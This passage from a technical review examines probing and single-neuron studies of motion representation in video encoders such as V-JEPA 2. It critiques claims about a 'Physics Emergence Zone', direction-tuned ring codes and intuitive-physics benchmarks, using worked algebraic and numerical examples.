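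Accuracy might have improved at this depth for almost any task, so Joseph and colleagues ran four control tasks on V-JEPA 2 Large. Three showed no jump at one third of the depth: counting objects in CLEVRER (synthetic clips of several moving and colliding objects), naming the object in ImageNet photographs, and classifying actions in Something-Something-v2 video clips. The fourth, telling clips with shuffled frames from correctly ordered ones, did show a jump. The zone therefore isn't a general effect of depth. The action task is a less clean control than the other two, though, because other researchers treat it as a test of motion. *Probing the Latent World* (Liu, 2026), for example, cites V-JEPA 2's score on it as evidence of motion understanding.

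A general sensitivity to breaks in continuity could explain both the IntPhys result and the result on shuffled clips, without any knowledge of how objects behave. An object that vanishes breaks the continuity of a clip, and so does a frame out of order.

### Speed, acceleration and direction of a rolling ball

Joseph and colleagues used their synthetic clips of a single ball rolling without friction to separate the quantities involved in motion. One set has 392 clips, covering 8 directions and 7 speeds (1 to 7 metres per second), with 7 starting points for each pairing of direction and speed. In a second set of 280 clips, the ball starts at rest and accelerates steadily. This set covers 8 directions, 5 accelerations (2 to 10 metres per second squared) and 7 starting points. Each clip has 16 frames and lasts two thirds of a second.

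Linear probes could read speed and the magnitude of acceleration from the earliest layers. Direction became reliably readable only at the Physics Emergence Zone, where R² reached 0.97 in V-JEPA 2 Large. The set contained eight directions, so this score means the probe can tell those eight apart, but the angles between them remain untested.

Averaging over tokens plausibly explains the difference. The average preserves the total amount of change between frames, which is larger for a faster ball whichever way it is going. Direction depends on where the change occurs relative to the ball, which averaging can easily lose. When Joseph and colleagues fitted probes at separate positions in the frame, they found that the early layers do contain partial signals about direction, each tied to a particular place. The averaged probe combines these signals and improves gradually with depth, while probes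 at single positions improve abruptly between layers 7 and 8.

For single neurons, the second result matters more, since an MLP neuron acts on one token at a time. If any neuron in V-JEPA 2 Large stands for direction of motion wherever the ball is, layer 8 and the layers just after it are the natural place to look. A speed neuron could sit much earlier. (A probe might also infer direction from the ball's position, which takes separate controls to detect.)

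The result for acceleration is harder to interpret than Joseph and colleagues acknowledge. They argue that because acceleration is readable as early as velocity, the encoder doesn't derive it from velocity, as a physics engine might. But every ball in the acceleration set starts at rest, so its velocity after t seconds is its acceleration times t. A ball that accelerates at 6 metres per second squared always averages 2 metres per second over the clip, and one that accelerates at 3 averages 1. A probe that read only average velocity would therefore score perfectly on acceleration. Separating the two would require clips in which balls with the same acceleration start at different speeds.

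Scenes with several objects give much weaker results. Joseph and colleagues fitted a separate velocity probe for each of 48 kinds of object in CLEVRER. The R² rose at about the same depth as before, which they take as confirmation of the zone. But in their plots, R² is at most about 0.35 for single objects and about 0.2 for averages by shape or material, so the probes explained at most about a third of the variance in an object's velocity.

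Averaging the tokens may partly explain the lower scores on CLEVRER. Suppose each object's tokens are the sum of one vector for what the object is and another for where it is heading. A red cube moving right and a blue ball moving left then give the same average as a red cube moving left and a blue ball moving right. No probe on that average could recover the cube's direction, even if the cube's own tokens encoded it clearly. The CLEVRER scores therefore don't establish that V-JEPA 2 loses track of objects in a crowd, but they do mean that the near-perfect scores for a lone ball may not carry over to ordinary video.

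### Do plausibility and direction share a code?

Plausibility and direction become readable at the same depth, so the encoder might compute plausibility from its representation of direction, much as a physics engine would. To test this, Joseph and colleagues compared the axes in activation space that the plausibility and direction probes use.

A single plausibility probe uses one axis, while a direction probe uses two because it predicts the sine and cosine of the angle. Further axes were found by removing the probe's axes from the activations, fitting another probe to what remained, and repeating until the probes did little better than chance. The axes found this way span a subspace. At layer 8 of V-JEPA 2 Large, the direction subspace has 136 dimensions and the plausibility subspace has 15, out of 1,024.

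If A and B are two such subspaces, and the columns of Q_A and Q_B are perpendicular unit vectors that span them, the overlap is

overlap = ‖Q_Aᵀ Q_B‖² / dim(B)

where the double bars mean that all the squared entries of the matrix are summed before the division. This is the average share of a B vector's squared length that lies inside A. It is 1 if A contains B and 0 if they are at right angles. A random subspace of k dimensions would have an expected overlap of k/1,024.

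| Compared with plausibility | Dimensions | Measured overlap | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction, layer 8 | 136 | 0.129 | 0.133 |
| Speed, layer 8 | 28 | 0.030 | 0.027 |
| Direction, layer 16 | 128 | 0.122 | 0.125 |
| Speed, layer 16 | 23 | 0.023 | 0.022 |
| Direction, layer 23 | 400 | 0.389 | 0.391 |
| Speed, layer 23 | 31 | 0.030 | 0.030 |

The agreement with chance is very close. Joseph and colleagues also remark that direction is closer to plausibility (at an average angle of 69 degrees) than speed is (81 degrees). But the direction subspace is closer only because it is bigger, since random subspaces of these sizes would make almost the same angles.

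This is good evidence against one simple form of sharing. If just one of the 15 plausibility dimensions at layer 8 lay entirely inside the direction subspace, the overlap would be about 0.19. But the encoder could still use direction to compute plausibility, although Joseph and colleagues conclude that it doesn't. For example, an MLP neuron might become active when a ball's direction late in the clip differs from its direction earlier. It would read direction along some axes, through W_in, and add its output along a different one, through W_out. A plausibility probe could then use the output axis, which may be at right angles to every direction axis even though the probe's answer depends entirely on direction.

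A probe's weights also needn't point along the axis where the network stores a quantity. In the earlier example, one neuron carries speed plus ten times brightness and the other carries ten times brightness alone. A change in speed moves the activations along (1, 0), but the probe that recovers speed has weights along (1, −1), 45 degrees away. The size of the direction subspace is also uncertain. The estimate is exactly 400 dimensions in each of the last four layers, which looks more like a limit on the number of probes than a property of the encoder.

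Joseph and colleagues attribute the common depth to shared attention heads in the zone, which draw on nearby tokens. That explanation is compatible with both separate subspaces and an encoder that calculates plausibility from direction.

### Disagreement over intuitive physics

Musa, Forghani and colleagues (2026) got a very different result on plausibility in *What, Where, and How*, although two of them also worked on the study by Joseph and colleagues. They trained linear classifiers on averaged activations from V-JEPA 2 Large and Giant and VideoMAE-v2 Giant. They measured performance by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen positive clip above a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 50 percent. On possible and impossible clips, the best layers scored only between about 43 and 54 percent in validation, and no depth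 did clearly better than chance.

The same method worked well for camera motion. Across 15 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether the camera pans left, the three encoders averaged between 90 and 94 on test clips. Scores peaked at around 60 to 70 percent of the depth, but much of the information was already readable at 20 percent, before the Physics Emergence Zone. Camera motion may be readable earlier than the ball's direction because a pan shifts the whole picture one way. The small motion signals in all the tokens then agree, so an average picks them up easily, whereas a ball affects only a few tokens.

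Musa and colleagues attribute their failure on plausibility to their dataset, IntPhys 2, which is newer than IntPhys and has 1,012 clips with more varied scenes and more complicated violations. The difference in data probably explains some of the gap, but other researchers found a signal in IntPhys 2 with the same two families of encoder. *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (Punzo, Caselli and colleagues, 2026) compared a linear probe, an MLP on the averaged activations, and an attentive probe with access to every token.

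They also scored the answers differently. IntPhys 2 groups its clips into scenes of four, two possible and two impossible. A scene counts as correct only if both possible clips score higher than both impossible ones, which a random ranking achieves one time in six. Their second test, adapted from the Minimal Video Pairs (MVP) benchmark, requires the right answer on each of two similar clips, which independent guesses achieve one time in four.

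| Encoder and test | Guessing | Linear | MLP | Attentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2, IntPhys 2 | 17% | 38.6% | 54.2% | 66.0% |
| VideoMAE-v2, IntPhys 2 | 17% | 51.0% | 47.7% | 58.8% |
| V-JEPA 2, MVP | 25% | 47.9% | 86.3% | 94.4% |
| VideoMAE-v2, MVP | 25% | 36.0% | 66.4% | 89.9% |

Even the linear probe on V-JEPA 2 got about 20 of the 51 test scenes in IntPhys 2 right, while guessing would get 8 or 9. Which encoder looks better depends on the probe and the test. The comparison between encoders is also noisy because there are so few scenes. V-JEPA 2's score with the attentive probe had a standard deviation of 11.8 points across training runs.

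Differences in scoring could explain much of the conflict over linear probes. Suppose a probe scores the possible clips of one scene 0.9 and 0.8 and the impossible ones 0.7 and 0.6. In a second, darker scene, it scores the possible clips 0.4 and 0.3 and the impossible ones 0.2 and 0.1. Punzo and colleagues would count both scenes as correct. The AUC also compares clips from different scenes, and the impossible clips of the first scene score higher than the possible clips of the second. The AUC is therefore only 75 percent, and with many scenes that differ this much, it would approach 50 percent.

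The split between training and test clips also matters. Punzo and colleagues kept all four clips of a scene on the same side. Musa and colleagues describe a 70/30 split without mentioning scenes. If their split separated clips of the same scene, a test clip would often have three near copies in the training set, only one of which shared its label. A classifier that relied on resemblance would then tend to give the wrong answer, which might be why some scores fell below 50.

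Some of the classifiers did badly even on their own training clips. For V-JEPA 2 Large, with all violation types combined, the training AUC was 25.8. Reversing that classifier's answers would have given 74.2, so something probably went wrong in the fitting. Judging by their list of layers, Musa and colleagues read the output of each MLP before the network adds it to the residual stream, so they could have missed information in the stream that bypassed the MLPs. For these reasons, their result is weak evidence that plausibility is absent from the encoders. It does suggest that no single linear rule separates possible from impossible clips across all the scenes of IntPhys 2.

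The high attentive scores don't necessarily mean that the encoder represents plausibility. When Punzo and colleagues retrained the attentive probes with shuffled labels, V-JEPA 2's score on IntPhys 2 fell to 11.8 percent, so the probe can't score well without a real relation between clips and labels. But it could still compute plausibility itself from simpler motion information in the tokens, as the new predictor on layer 0 apparently did.

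They also tested the trained probes on clips with shuffled frames. On MVP, shuffling lowered the score of V-JEPA 2's attentive probe by 30 points. On IntPhys 2, it lowered the score of V-JEPA 2's linear probe by 10 points, but neither the linear nor the attentive score changed for the newer V-JEPA 2.1. A probe that works equally well on shuffled frames can't be relying on the direction of motion, so some of what counts as intuitive physics on IntPhys 2 must come from other cues.

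This comparison also doesn't settle where in the network plausibility appears. Punzo and colleagues tested only four depths per encoder, a quarter of the network apart, which is too coarse to confirm or refute a jump one third of the way through. On IntPhys 2, their MLP probe on V-JEPA 2 was at chance a quarter of the way through the network and did best at three quarters. On MVP, it did best at the final layer, whereas Joseph and colleagues' IntPhys scores declined towards the output.

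### Discrete symbols and single frames

Liu tried a readout that needs no labels. A small module learned eight reference vectors from the activations of a frozen V-JEPA 2 Large and replaced each activation vector with a symbol for the nearest reference vector. Liu then compared pairs of action categories chosen to differ in grasp angle, object shape or motion timing. The frequencies of the eight symbols differed significantly in every comparison, but a symbol carried only 0.036 to 0.117 bits of information about the category, compared with the 1 bit needed to tell two equally common categories apart. The categories also differ in many ways besides the intended one, and none of the comparisons varied speed or direction directly, so the results add little to the evidence from the rolling ball.

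Related models that encode one frame at a time face a more basic limit. In *Frozen in a Frame*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out that, without motion blur, a ball moving left and a ball moving right look identical at the instant they pass the same spot. An encoder of any size that receives only that frame must give both the same vector. They tested this on four released versions of LeWM, a model that predicts the next frame's vector from the current one and an action. Linear probes read position with an R² of about 0.94 to 0.98 but did no better than chance on velocity.

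The limit doesn't apply to V-JEPA 2 or VideoMAE, whose tokens each span two frames and exchange information across the whole clip. But Zhang and colleagues also found no readable velocity when they gave the probe the vectors of three successive frames, which should in principle have let it subtract one position from another. Small errors in position may be enough to prevent this, even in a layer that encodes position very accurately. At an R² of 0.95, the typical error is about 22 percent of the spread of positions, which would hide the motion of an object that moves by 1 percent of that spread per frame.

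Zhang and colleagues first obtained an R² of about 0.86 for velocity by splitting their data by frame. This put neighbouring frames, which are nearly identical and have nearly the same velocity, in both the training and test sets. The high score disappeared when they kept all frames from each episode in the same set.

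## Direction-tuned neurons in V-JEPA 2

In V-JEPA 2 Large, single tokens start to carry a clear signal about a ball's direction at layer 8. Joseph and colleagues examined the MLP units in this layer individually, using their clips of a rolling ball. They report that most of the units are tuned to direction and that the preferred directions cover the full circle, which they call a ring-shaped population code. This is the most direct evidence so far about single neurons and motion in a video encoder, but it is weaker than it seems because random mixtures of the same units would also form a ring.

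### Fitting a cosine to each unit

For each unit, Joseph and colleagues model the activation y as

y = b₀ + b₁ cos θ + b₂ sin θ + ε

where θ is the ball's direction and ε is whatever the formula leaves unexplained. They fit the three coefficients by ridge regression, which is least squares with a small penalty on large coefficients. A cosine plus a sine is just a shifted cosine, so the same model can be written as

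y = b₀ + g cos(θ − θ_pref) + ε

g = √(b₁² + b₂²)

θ_pref = arctan2(b₂, b₁)

Here θ_pref is the unit's preferred direction and g is its tuning gain, which measures how strongly the activation depends on direction. The function arctan2 is a version of the arctangent that uses the signs of both its inputs, so opposite directions give different angles.

Suppose a unit has b₀ = 2, b₁ = 0.6 and b₂ = 0.8. Its gain is 1 and its preferred direction is 53 degrees. The fitted activation is 3 for a ball moving at 53 degrees and 1 for a ball moving the opposite way. No clip shows a ball moving at 53 degrees, so the fit estimates the peak from the unit's responses to the eight directions in the clips.

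R² measures tuning strength, with five-fold cross-validation as for the probes. It is separate from the gain, so a unit whose activation varies only between 1.00 and 1.01 can still have an R² of 1 if nothing but direction changes its activation.

Each fit covers one unit at one token position. A clip has 1,568 tokens, and a unit can have a different score and preferred direction at each. To plot them, Joseph and colleagues draw a heatmap with one row per unit and 24 columns, each covering 15 degrees of preferred direction. If a unit's preferred direction falls in the same column at several tokens, they keep only the highest of those scores. They then sort the rows by the column in which each unit scores highest.

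Sorting rows this way produces a diagonal band from any data, including noise, so the evidence for direction tuning is how high the scores are and how evenly the rows spread over the columns. A more serious problem is that taking the maximum over tokens hides how consistent a unit is. A unit tuned at only one of the 1,568 tokens can get the same score as one tuned the same way at every token, and a unit that prefers rightward motion at one token and upward motion at another scores high in two columns. Chance is a smaller concern because, with 392 clips, the best of 1,568 independent fits to pure noise would have an R² of only about 0.04.

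### The ring, and why speed doesn't have one

At layer 8, Joseph and colleagues found preferred directions all around the circle, and the response curves of individual units looked smooth and sinusoidal. At layer 0, the tuning was sporadic and showed no such order. They write that most units at the end of the zone are strongly tuned, but they don't give the share or the score that counts as strong. Their plot for layer 8 shows the top direction-selective units, so readers can't get either figure from it.

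They say the ring emerges sharply at the Physics Emergence Zone and illustrate this by comparing layers 0 and 8. *Causal State Variables in V-JEPA 2 Latents*, a separate study of the same encoder, gives some reason to look at the layers in between. On 400 synthetic clips, a linear probe identified which of eight directions an object was moving in with 96 percent accuracy at layer 4 and 100 percent by layer 7. This doesn't necessarily conflict with a sharp change at layer 8, because the probe only needs the eight groups to be separable, whereas the cosine fit needs the responses to follow the order of the directions around the circle. But the probe results leave open the possibility that the ring forms gradually over several layers.

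For speed, the fitted model is a parabola:

y = c₀ + c₁r + c₂r² + ε

where r is the ball's speed. If c₂ is negative, the parabola has a peak, and the unit's preferred speed is −c₁/(2c₂). With c₁ = 4 and c₂ = −0.5, for example, the preferred speed is 4 metres per second. Preferred speeds outside the tested range are moved to the nearest end of it. Joseph and colleagues found no circular organisation for speed and take this as a qualitative difference from direction.

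I don't think much follows from this difference, 

because speed isn't circular in the first place. Slow and fast are opposite ends of a line, so the most that could have appeared is a spread of preferred speeds from slow to fast. Even that isn't needed for speed to have its own neurons. A unit whose activation simply equalled the speed would be the cleanest speed neuron possible, but it would have no preferred speed, since c₂ would be 0. With a little noise in the fit, c₂ would come out slightly above or below 0, and the unit would end up with either no peak or a meaningless one at the edge of the range. How well the parabola fits each unit would be more informative, but Joseph and colleagues don't report how many units it fits well.

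### Random mixtures form a ring too

Joseph and colleagues don't discuss whether the ring depends on looking at neurons in particular. Some simple algebra suggests that it doesn't. Let h be the vector of a layer's activations at one token. Fitting the cosine model to every unit at once gives

h = μ + u cos θ + w sin θ + n

where μ is the average activation vector, u collects every unit's b₁, w collects every unit's b₂, and n is everything uncorrelated with cos θ and sin θ, such as the effects of speed. If a linear probe can recover both cos θ and sin θ from h, then u and w are both nonzero and don't lie along the same line.

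Now take a mixture of the units with random weights q. Its activation is

q · h = q · μ + (q · u) cos θ + (q · w) sin θ + q · n

This has the same form as the model for a single unit, with b₁ = q · u and b₂ = q · w. The mixture is therefore sinusoidally tuned, and its preferred direction is arctan2(q · w, q · u). Since q is random, the preferred direction can be any angle. All angles are equally likely if u and w are perpendicular and have equal length; otherwise, some are more likely than others.

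A made-up layer of four units shows how misleading the ring can be. Let s be speed and p be position, and suppose that cos θ, sin θ, s and p are uncorrelated and have equal variance. In one version of the layer, each of these variables has its own unit, while in the other, the layer is rotated so that every unit mixes all four.

| Version | Activation | R² for direction | Preferred direction |
|---|---|---|---|
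| Separate | cos θ | 1 | 0° |
| Separate | sin θ | 1 | 90° |
| Separate | s | 0 | none |
| Separate | p | 0 | none |
| Mixed | ½(cos θ + sin θ + s + p) | 0.5 | 45° |
| Mixed | ½(−cos θ + sin θ − s + p) | 0.5 | 135° |
| Mixed | ½(−cos θ − sin θ + s + p) | 0.5 | 225° |
| Mixed | ½(cos θ − sin θ − s + p) | 0.5 | 315° |

The mixed version has the ring. All of its units are tuned to direction and their preferred directions are evenly spaced, but none of the units is monosemantic. In the separate version, only half of the units are tuned to direction and there is no ring.

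The average R² is 0.5 in both versions because a rotation changes neither the layer's total variance nor the part of it that direction explains. If each unit is weighted by its variance, the average score is exactly the same for the neurons as for any rotated set of axes. Widespread tuning is therefore a property of the layer as a whole. A rotation can, however, change how unequal the scores are. If a few neurons were dedicated to direction, they would score near 1 and most others near 0, and a random rotation would bring the scores closer together.

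High scores among the top units aren't good evidence of dedicated neurons either. Each MLP in V-JEPA 2 Large has 4,096 hidden neurons, going by the default settings in Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* (a hidden layer four times as wide as the token vector). Suppose direction explains 20 percent of a layer's variance, along two perpendicular axes of equal strength, and the rest is spread over many other axes. A typical random mixture of these axes would then have an R² of about 0.15, but the best of 4,096 would reach about 0.7.

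The distribution of gains could still distinguish the neurons from random mixtures. If we plot each random mixture as a point (b₁, b₂), the points form a round cloud that is densest in the middle. Neurons with about the same gain would instead form a thin ring with an empty centre. But the centre would also be empty if we plotted only the most strongly tuned units or scaled every gain to 1. To rule out these explanations for a ring, we would need the gains of all the units in the layer, which Joseph and colleagues don't report.

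The natural check is the random-rotation control from *Network Dissection*, but the neuron analysis, as reported, doesn't include it. The analysis compares layer 8 with layer 0, but by the argument above, a ring should appear in any layer where cos θ and sin θ make up a good part of the variance. The comparison therefore mostly repeats what the probes had already found. *Causal State Variables in V-JEPA 2 Latents* uses random directions as controls for the effect of removing a whole subspace, which doesn't test whether neurons are special.

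The ring is also compatible with a compact, physics-engine-like variable. In the derivation, the layer stores direction as two numbers, cos θ and sin θ, along two axes, and every unit that reads from those axes is still part of the ring. Joseph and colleagues' argument for a distributed code must therefore depend on their other evidence, mainly the number of axes they had to change to steer the decoded direction.

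### The comparison with area MT

Joseph and colleagues compare the ring to the middle temporal area (MT), a region of the primate visual cortex that specialises in motion. They cite Albright's 1984 recordings from macaques, in which MT cells preferred different directions that together covered the full circle. They also cite a 2006 paper by Jazayeri and Movshon on how the brain could read a quantity from many tuned cells by taking a weighted sum of their responses. The abstract of the ICML version, published in July 2026, gives the comparison more prominence and calls the encoder's representations "brain-like".

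The resemblance is real, but it is weak evidence that the encoder and the brain work in similar ways, because any layer with a linear code for direction would show it. Nor is it evidence for monosemantic neurons. MT cells respond to speed and depth as well as direction, so a unit that behaved like one would be tuned to direction without being monosemantic.

Joseph and colleagues also write that speed becomes available before direction in the encoder, and that this mirrors the path from V1, the first visual area of the cortex, to MT. They cite reviews of motion processing by Born and Bradley (2005) and by Pasternak and Tadin (2020). But many cells in V1 are already selective for direction, each within its own small part of the visual field, and MT combines their signals over larger areas. This is a better match for their finding that the early layers carry direction signals tied to particular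 places, which later become readable across the frame, than for their claim about speed.

MT cells tend to respond to a narrower range of directions than a cosine tuning curve would predict, and are nearly silent for the rest. By contrast, Joseph and colleagues describe the units in V-JEPA 2 as smoothly sinusoidal. This difference matters for the question of single neurons because a plain linear mixture would also look sinusoidal. Whether the encoder's neurons are tuned that broadly depends on where in the MLP the measurements were made.

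### Before or after the nonlinearity

The paper describes the tuned units as belonging to "fc1/fc2". These are the MLP's two linear maps, as named in Stanford's *mstar.model.vjepa2.components.layers*, the documentation of a port of the model. In the notation used earlier, fc1 applies W_in and fc2 applies W_out, with the nonlinearity between them.

For each token, fc2 produces 1,024 outputs. Each is a weighted sum of all 4,096 hidden neurons, not a hidden neuron itself. The network adds these outputs to the residual stream, whose coordinates are arbitrary, so there is no particular reason to expect a single output to represent a single feature.

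Each output of fc1 is the value of one hidden neuron before the nonlinearity, and it is a linear function of the token's normalised vector. If that vector encodes cos θ and sin θ linearly, almost any fc1 weights, even untrained ones, will produce sinusoidal tuning. Only the activations after the nonlinearity can show whether the network has aligned its features with its neurons.

The cosine fit has a drawback there too, because it gives lower scores to more selective neurons. The table shows R² for four noiseless neurons tested on the eight directions.

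| Activation | Directions with a response | R² of the cosine fit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 + cos θ | 7 of 8 | 1.00 |
| ReLU(cos θ) | 3 of 8 | 0.79 |
| ReLU(cos θ − 0.5) | 3 of 8 | 0.68 |
| ReLU(cos θ − 0.8) | 1 of 8 | 0.29 |

The last neuron detects rightward motion perfectly on these clips, yet it has by far the lowest score. A neuron that responded equally to leftward and rightward motion, and not at all to vertical motion, would score 0. The neurons with the highest scores will mostly be those with broad, sinusoidal tuning.

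Including fc2 makes this worse. Suppose a layer had eight hidden neurons, each active for exactly one of the eight directions. An fc2 output that weighted each neuron by the cosine of its direction would equal cos θ on every clip and score 1, while each hidden neuron would score 0.29.

### What would show that the neurons are special

One sign would be tuning narrower than a cosine after the nonlinearity, with a single peak and little or no response over most of the circle. A random mixture of such neurons would add up many narrow peaks with positive and negative weights, so its tuning curve would usually have bumps and dips all the way round.

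Narrow tuning alone doesn't show that training shaped a neuron for direction. ReLU cuts off the negative half of any cosine, so even a neuron with random incoming weights can have a fairly narrow response. A fair comparison would keep each neuron's offset and replace its incoming weights with random ones of the same overall size. If the trained neurons were clearly more narrowly tuned than these, or responded less to things other than direction, that would suggest that training had shaped them for direction.

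The other sign would be neurons that encode motion direction more purely than randomly rotated axes do. We could record all 4,096 activations after the nonlinearity, rotate them at random, and measure how much of the variance in each coordinate is explained by motion direction before and after. Using a separate average for each of the eight directions would be better than fitting a cosine, which would penalise narrowly tuned neurons. If the best neurons clearly beat the best rotated axes, as single units did for visual concepts in AlexNet, the neurons would describe the layer better than arbitrary axes. If they didn't, the ring would be a property of the layer as a whole, and there would be no reason to single out direction neurons.

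### What a fit with one variable leaves out

Even a neuron that passed these tests might not encode direction alone. The direction fit has no term for speed and the speed fit has none for direction, so a neuron that combines the two can look like a pure direction neuron. For example, a neuron whose activation equals the horizontal velocity, v_x = r cos θ, responds seven times as strongly to a ball moving right at 7 metres per second as to one moving right at 1. Over the seven speeds in the clips, the direction fit gives this neuron an R² of 0.80. The speed fit gives it an R² of 0, because its responses to rightward and leftward motion cancel out at every speed. Together, the two fits would wrongly suggest that it is strongly tuned to direction and not tuned to speed.

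The two fits can't distinguish this neuron from one tuned to cos θ with some unrelated noise. A model that includes both variables and their products, r cos θ and r sin θ, could separate the two cases.

Position causes a similar problem, and the rolling-ball clips don't remove it. The balls start at random points near the centre of the floor, so a ball on the right at the end of a clip has usually moved right. A neuron might be active whenever the ball ends up right of centre, however it got there. With the starting points and speeds in these clips, the direction fit would give that neuron an R² of roughly 0.45 and a preferred direction of rightward. Similar neurons for the other sides of the frame would have the other preferred directions, and together they would form a ring even though none of them responds to motion.

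## Telling motion apart from position and appearance

Appearance can be mistaken for motion, just as position can. If the clips of rightward motion mostly show a hand reaching in from the left, for example, a neuron that responds to the hand will seem tuned to rightward motion. To conclude that a neuron represents motion, we need clips in which position and appearance don't predict the motion.

### A position detector that passes as a direction neuron

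Joseph and colleagues describe their rolling-ball clips in enough detail to work out how large the effect of position can be. The calculation below is original to this report and concerns a hypothetical unit.

Suppose a unit has activation 1 if the ball is in the right half of the last frame, and 0 otherwise. The starting points are spread evenly over 4 metres, from 2 metres left of centre to 2 metres right of it. In a clip of 0.67 seconds, a ball at 4 metres per second travels 2.67 metres, so it shifts to the right by 2.67 cos θ, where θ is its direction. The share of balls that end in the right half is therefore

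(2 + 2.67 cos θ) / 4

with anything above 1 counted as 1 and anything below 0 as 0. At 45 degrees, for example, the shift is 1.89 metres, so only balls that start in the leftmost 0.11 metres fail to cross the centre line.

| Direction of motion | Share of clips that activate the unit |
|---|---|
| 0° (right) | 1.00 |
| 45° | 0.97 |
| 90° (up) | 0.50 |
| 135° | 0.03 |
| 180° (left) | 0.00 |

The three downward directions mirror the upward ones. (The figures ignore the possibility that a ball leaves the view.)

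The unit is active in half of all clips, so its activation has a variance of 0.25. The best-fitting cosine is 0.5 + 0.58 cos θ, which has a variance of 0.58²/2, or 0.17. R² is therefore 0.17/0.25, or about 0.68, and the preferred direction is exactly rightward. But the unit responds only to the ball's position, and would be just as active if the ball had sat still in the right half for the whole clip. Using a separate average for each direction gives a similar R² of 0.69, so it doesn't reveal the problem either.

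The score is 0.06 at 1 metre per second, because the ball ends close to where it started, and rises to 0.73 at 5 metres per second and above. Direction tuning that nearly disappears for slow balls is therefore a sign that a unit may be tracking position rather than motion, though a real motion detector might also miss slow movement. A graded position unit scores higher than this one across all seven speeds. If its activation equals the ball's final horizontal position, direction explains about 60 percent of its variance.

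Fitting each token separately, as Joseph and colleagues do, can also produce false tuning. A unit might respond to any ball at its own token, however the ball is moving. No ball starts more than 2 metres right of centre, so a ball that passes a token 3 metres to the right must be moving right, either straight or diagonally. The fit at that token would therefore give the unit a rightward preferred direction, while the fit at a token on the far left would give it a leftward one. The R² at any one token would be low, because few balls pass over exactly that spot, but the preferred direction would come entirely from the layout of the clips.

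### An image encoder that reads motion direction

Position can also reveal the direction of motion in natural video. In *V-JEPA-LM*, Kim, Kim and Choi (2026) took 1,200 Something-Something-v2 clips of people handling everyday objects and made a reversed, a half-speed and a mirrored copy of each. They then tested whether linear probes on frozen encoders could tell forward from backward playback, normal from half speed, and left-to-right from right-to-left motion. One of the encoders, SigLIP, learned from captioned images and processes each frame separately. Another, ViCLIP, also learned from captions but processes the frames together.

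| Encoder | Time direction | Speed | Motion direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP | 65.3% | 73.5% | 97.4% |
| ViCLIP | 56.9% | 70.3% | 97.5% |
| VideoMAE Large | 65.1% | 76.8% | 95.7% |
| V-JEPA 2.1 Large | 80.8% | 81.2% | 98.8% |
| V-JEPA 2.1 Giant | 79.7% | 84.7% | 98.6% |

Guessing gives 50 percent on all three tasks. The probe on SigLIP predicts motion direction almost as well as the one on V-JEPA and slightly better than the one on VideoMAE, even though none of SigLIP's vectors can contain a comparison between frames.

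Kim and colleagues note that a probe can solve this task using only the object's position at the first time step. An object pushed from left to right usually starts on the left, and mirroring the clip switches the starting side as well as the direction of motion. In the rolling-ball clips, the end point depends on direction but the starting point does not, so a researcher who checked only the first frame for clues would miss the problem.

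The other two tasks separate the encoders better, but appearance still gives some help. SigLIP produces the same vectors for a reversed clip, in the opposite order. A probe that sees the order can use it to detect the reversal, for example if a hand is in view more often at the end of a clip than at the start. A half-speed copy may stop before the action is finished, and a probe can detect this from a single late frame.

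A harder test of speed removes more of these clues. Kim and colleagues stacked two copies of a clip, covering different lengths of time, in one picture and asked whether one copy was faster or slower than the other, or the same speed. Both copies show the same scene, so recognising the objects doesn't help. The probe on V-JEPA scored 86.7 percent and the one on SigLIP 36.4 percent, barely better than the 33.3 percent from guessing.

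V-JEPA also outperforms SigLIP on motion direction when the readout can't use the layout of the tokens. Kim and colleagues averaged all the tokens of each clip and read direction from a single axis, the average difference between clips with rightward and leftward motion. This readout scored 49.0 percent on SigLIP, 79.3 percent on VideoMAE, and 70.4 and 81.2 percent on the two sizes of V-JEPA. The video encoders' tokens thus contain information about direction that SigLIP's seem to lack. That information might still be partly about position, because a token's vector can encode the token's place in the frame, and averaging doesn't necessarily remove that.

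### What Joseph and colleagues can reply

The strongest reply to the position objection is the probe's accuracy on the rolling ball. At the Physics Emergence Zone, the probe on averaged activations reads direction with an R² of 0.97, higher than the ball's final position alone allows. A linear readout of final position would reach only about 0.6. Even an ideal readout would fall short, because the slowest balls move just two thirds of a metre, and for more than 40 percent of them the final position is equally likely under all eight directions. These balls, and a smaller share of those at 2 metres per second, would limit R² to about 0.92 even if every other ball's final position revealed its direction perfectly. (This too is an original calculation from the published dimensions.) A layer that recorded both the start and the end of the path could do better, but it would then contain the ball's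 displacement, which is information about motion.

Joseph and colleagues also tested whether the model encodes direction the same way across the frame. They trained probes on tokens from one half of the frame and applied them to tokens from the other half. The probes transferred poorly in the early layers, but transfer improved sharply at the Physics Emergence Zone, around layer 8 of V-JEPA 2 Large.

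This result shows that the layer has axes for direction that work in more than one place. If every location had its own axes, a probe trained on tokens in the left half of the frame would fail on tokens in the right half. The result is weaker evidence that the probe reads motion. By this depth, attention has spread information about the ball across the frame, so a token can carry the ball's direction even if the ball never passes it. Attention could also have spread the ball's final position, for example that it ended up on the right. A probe that read this position from tokens on the left would work on tokens on the right too.

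The high score of the averaged probe doesn't settle this, because the transfer test used probes on single tokens. Those reach an R² of only 0.72 in the same encoder, and the ball's final position might explain that score. A stricter test would split the clips by where the ball travels, rather than the tokens by where they sit. A probe trained only on balls in the left half would then make systematic errors on balls in the right half if it relied on position.

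Even perfect transfer would not show whether single units encode direction separately from position, because a probe can combine units so that position cancels, as brightness did in the earlier example. If one unit's activation is cos θ + p and another's is cos θ − p, where p is the ball's position, uncorrelated with cos θ and with the same variance, their sum depends only on direction, even though position accounts for half of each unit's variance.

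The separate fits at each token already provide some of the missing evidence. Comparing a unit's preferred directions on the left and right of the frame would show whether its tuning is at least consistent. A unit that only responds to a ball at its own token would fail this check, but a unit that received the ball's final position through attention could pass.

### Static and dynamic units in earlier video networks

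Before V-JEPA 2, researchers had tried to count the motion-dependent units in video networks. Kowal, Siam and colleagues (2022), in *A Deeper Dive Into What Deep Spatiotemporal Networks Encode*, mostly studied networks trained on human labels to recognize actions. They called information static if a single frame provides it and dynamic if it takes several frames. Dynamic information includes motion but also other changes, such as the flashing of a stationary light.

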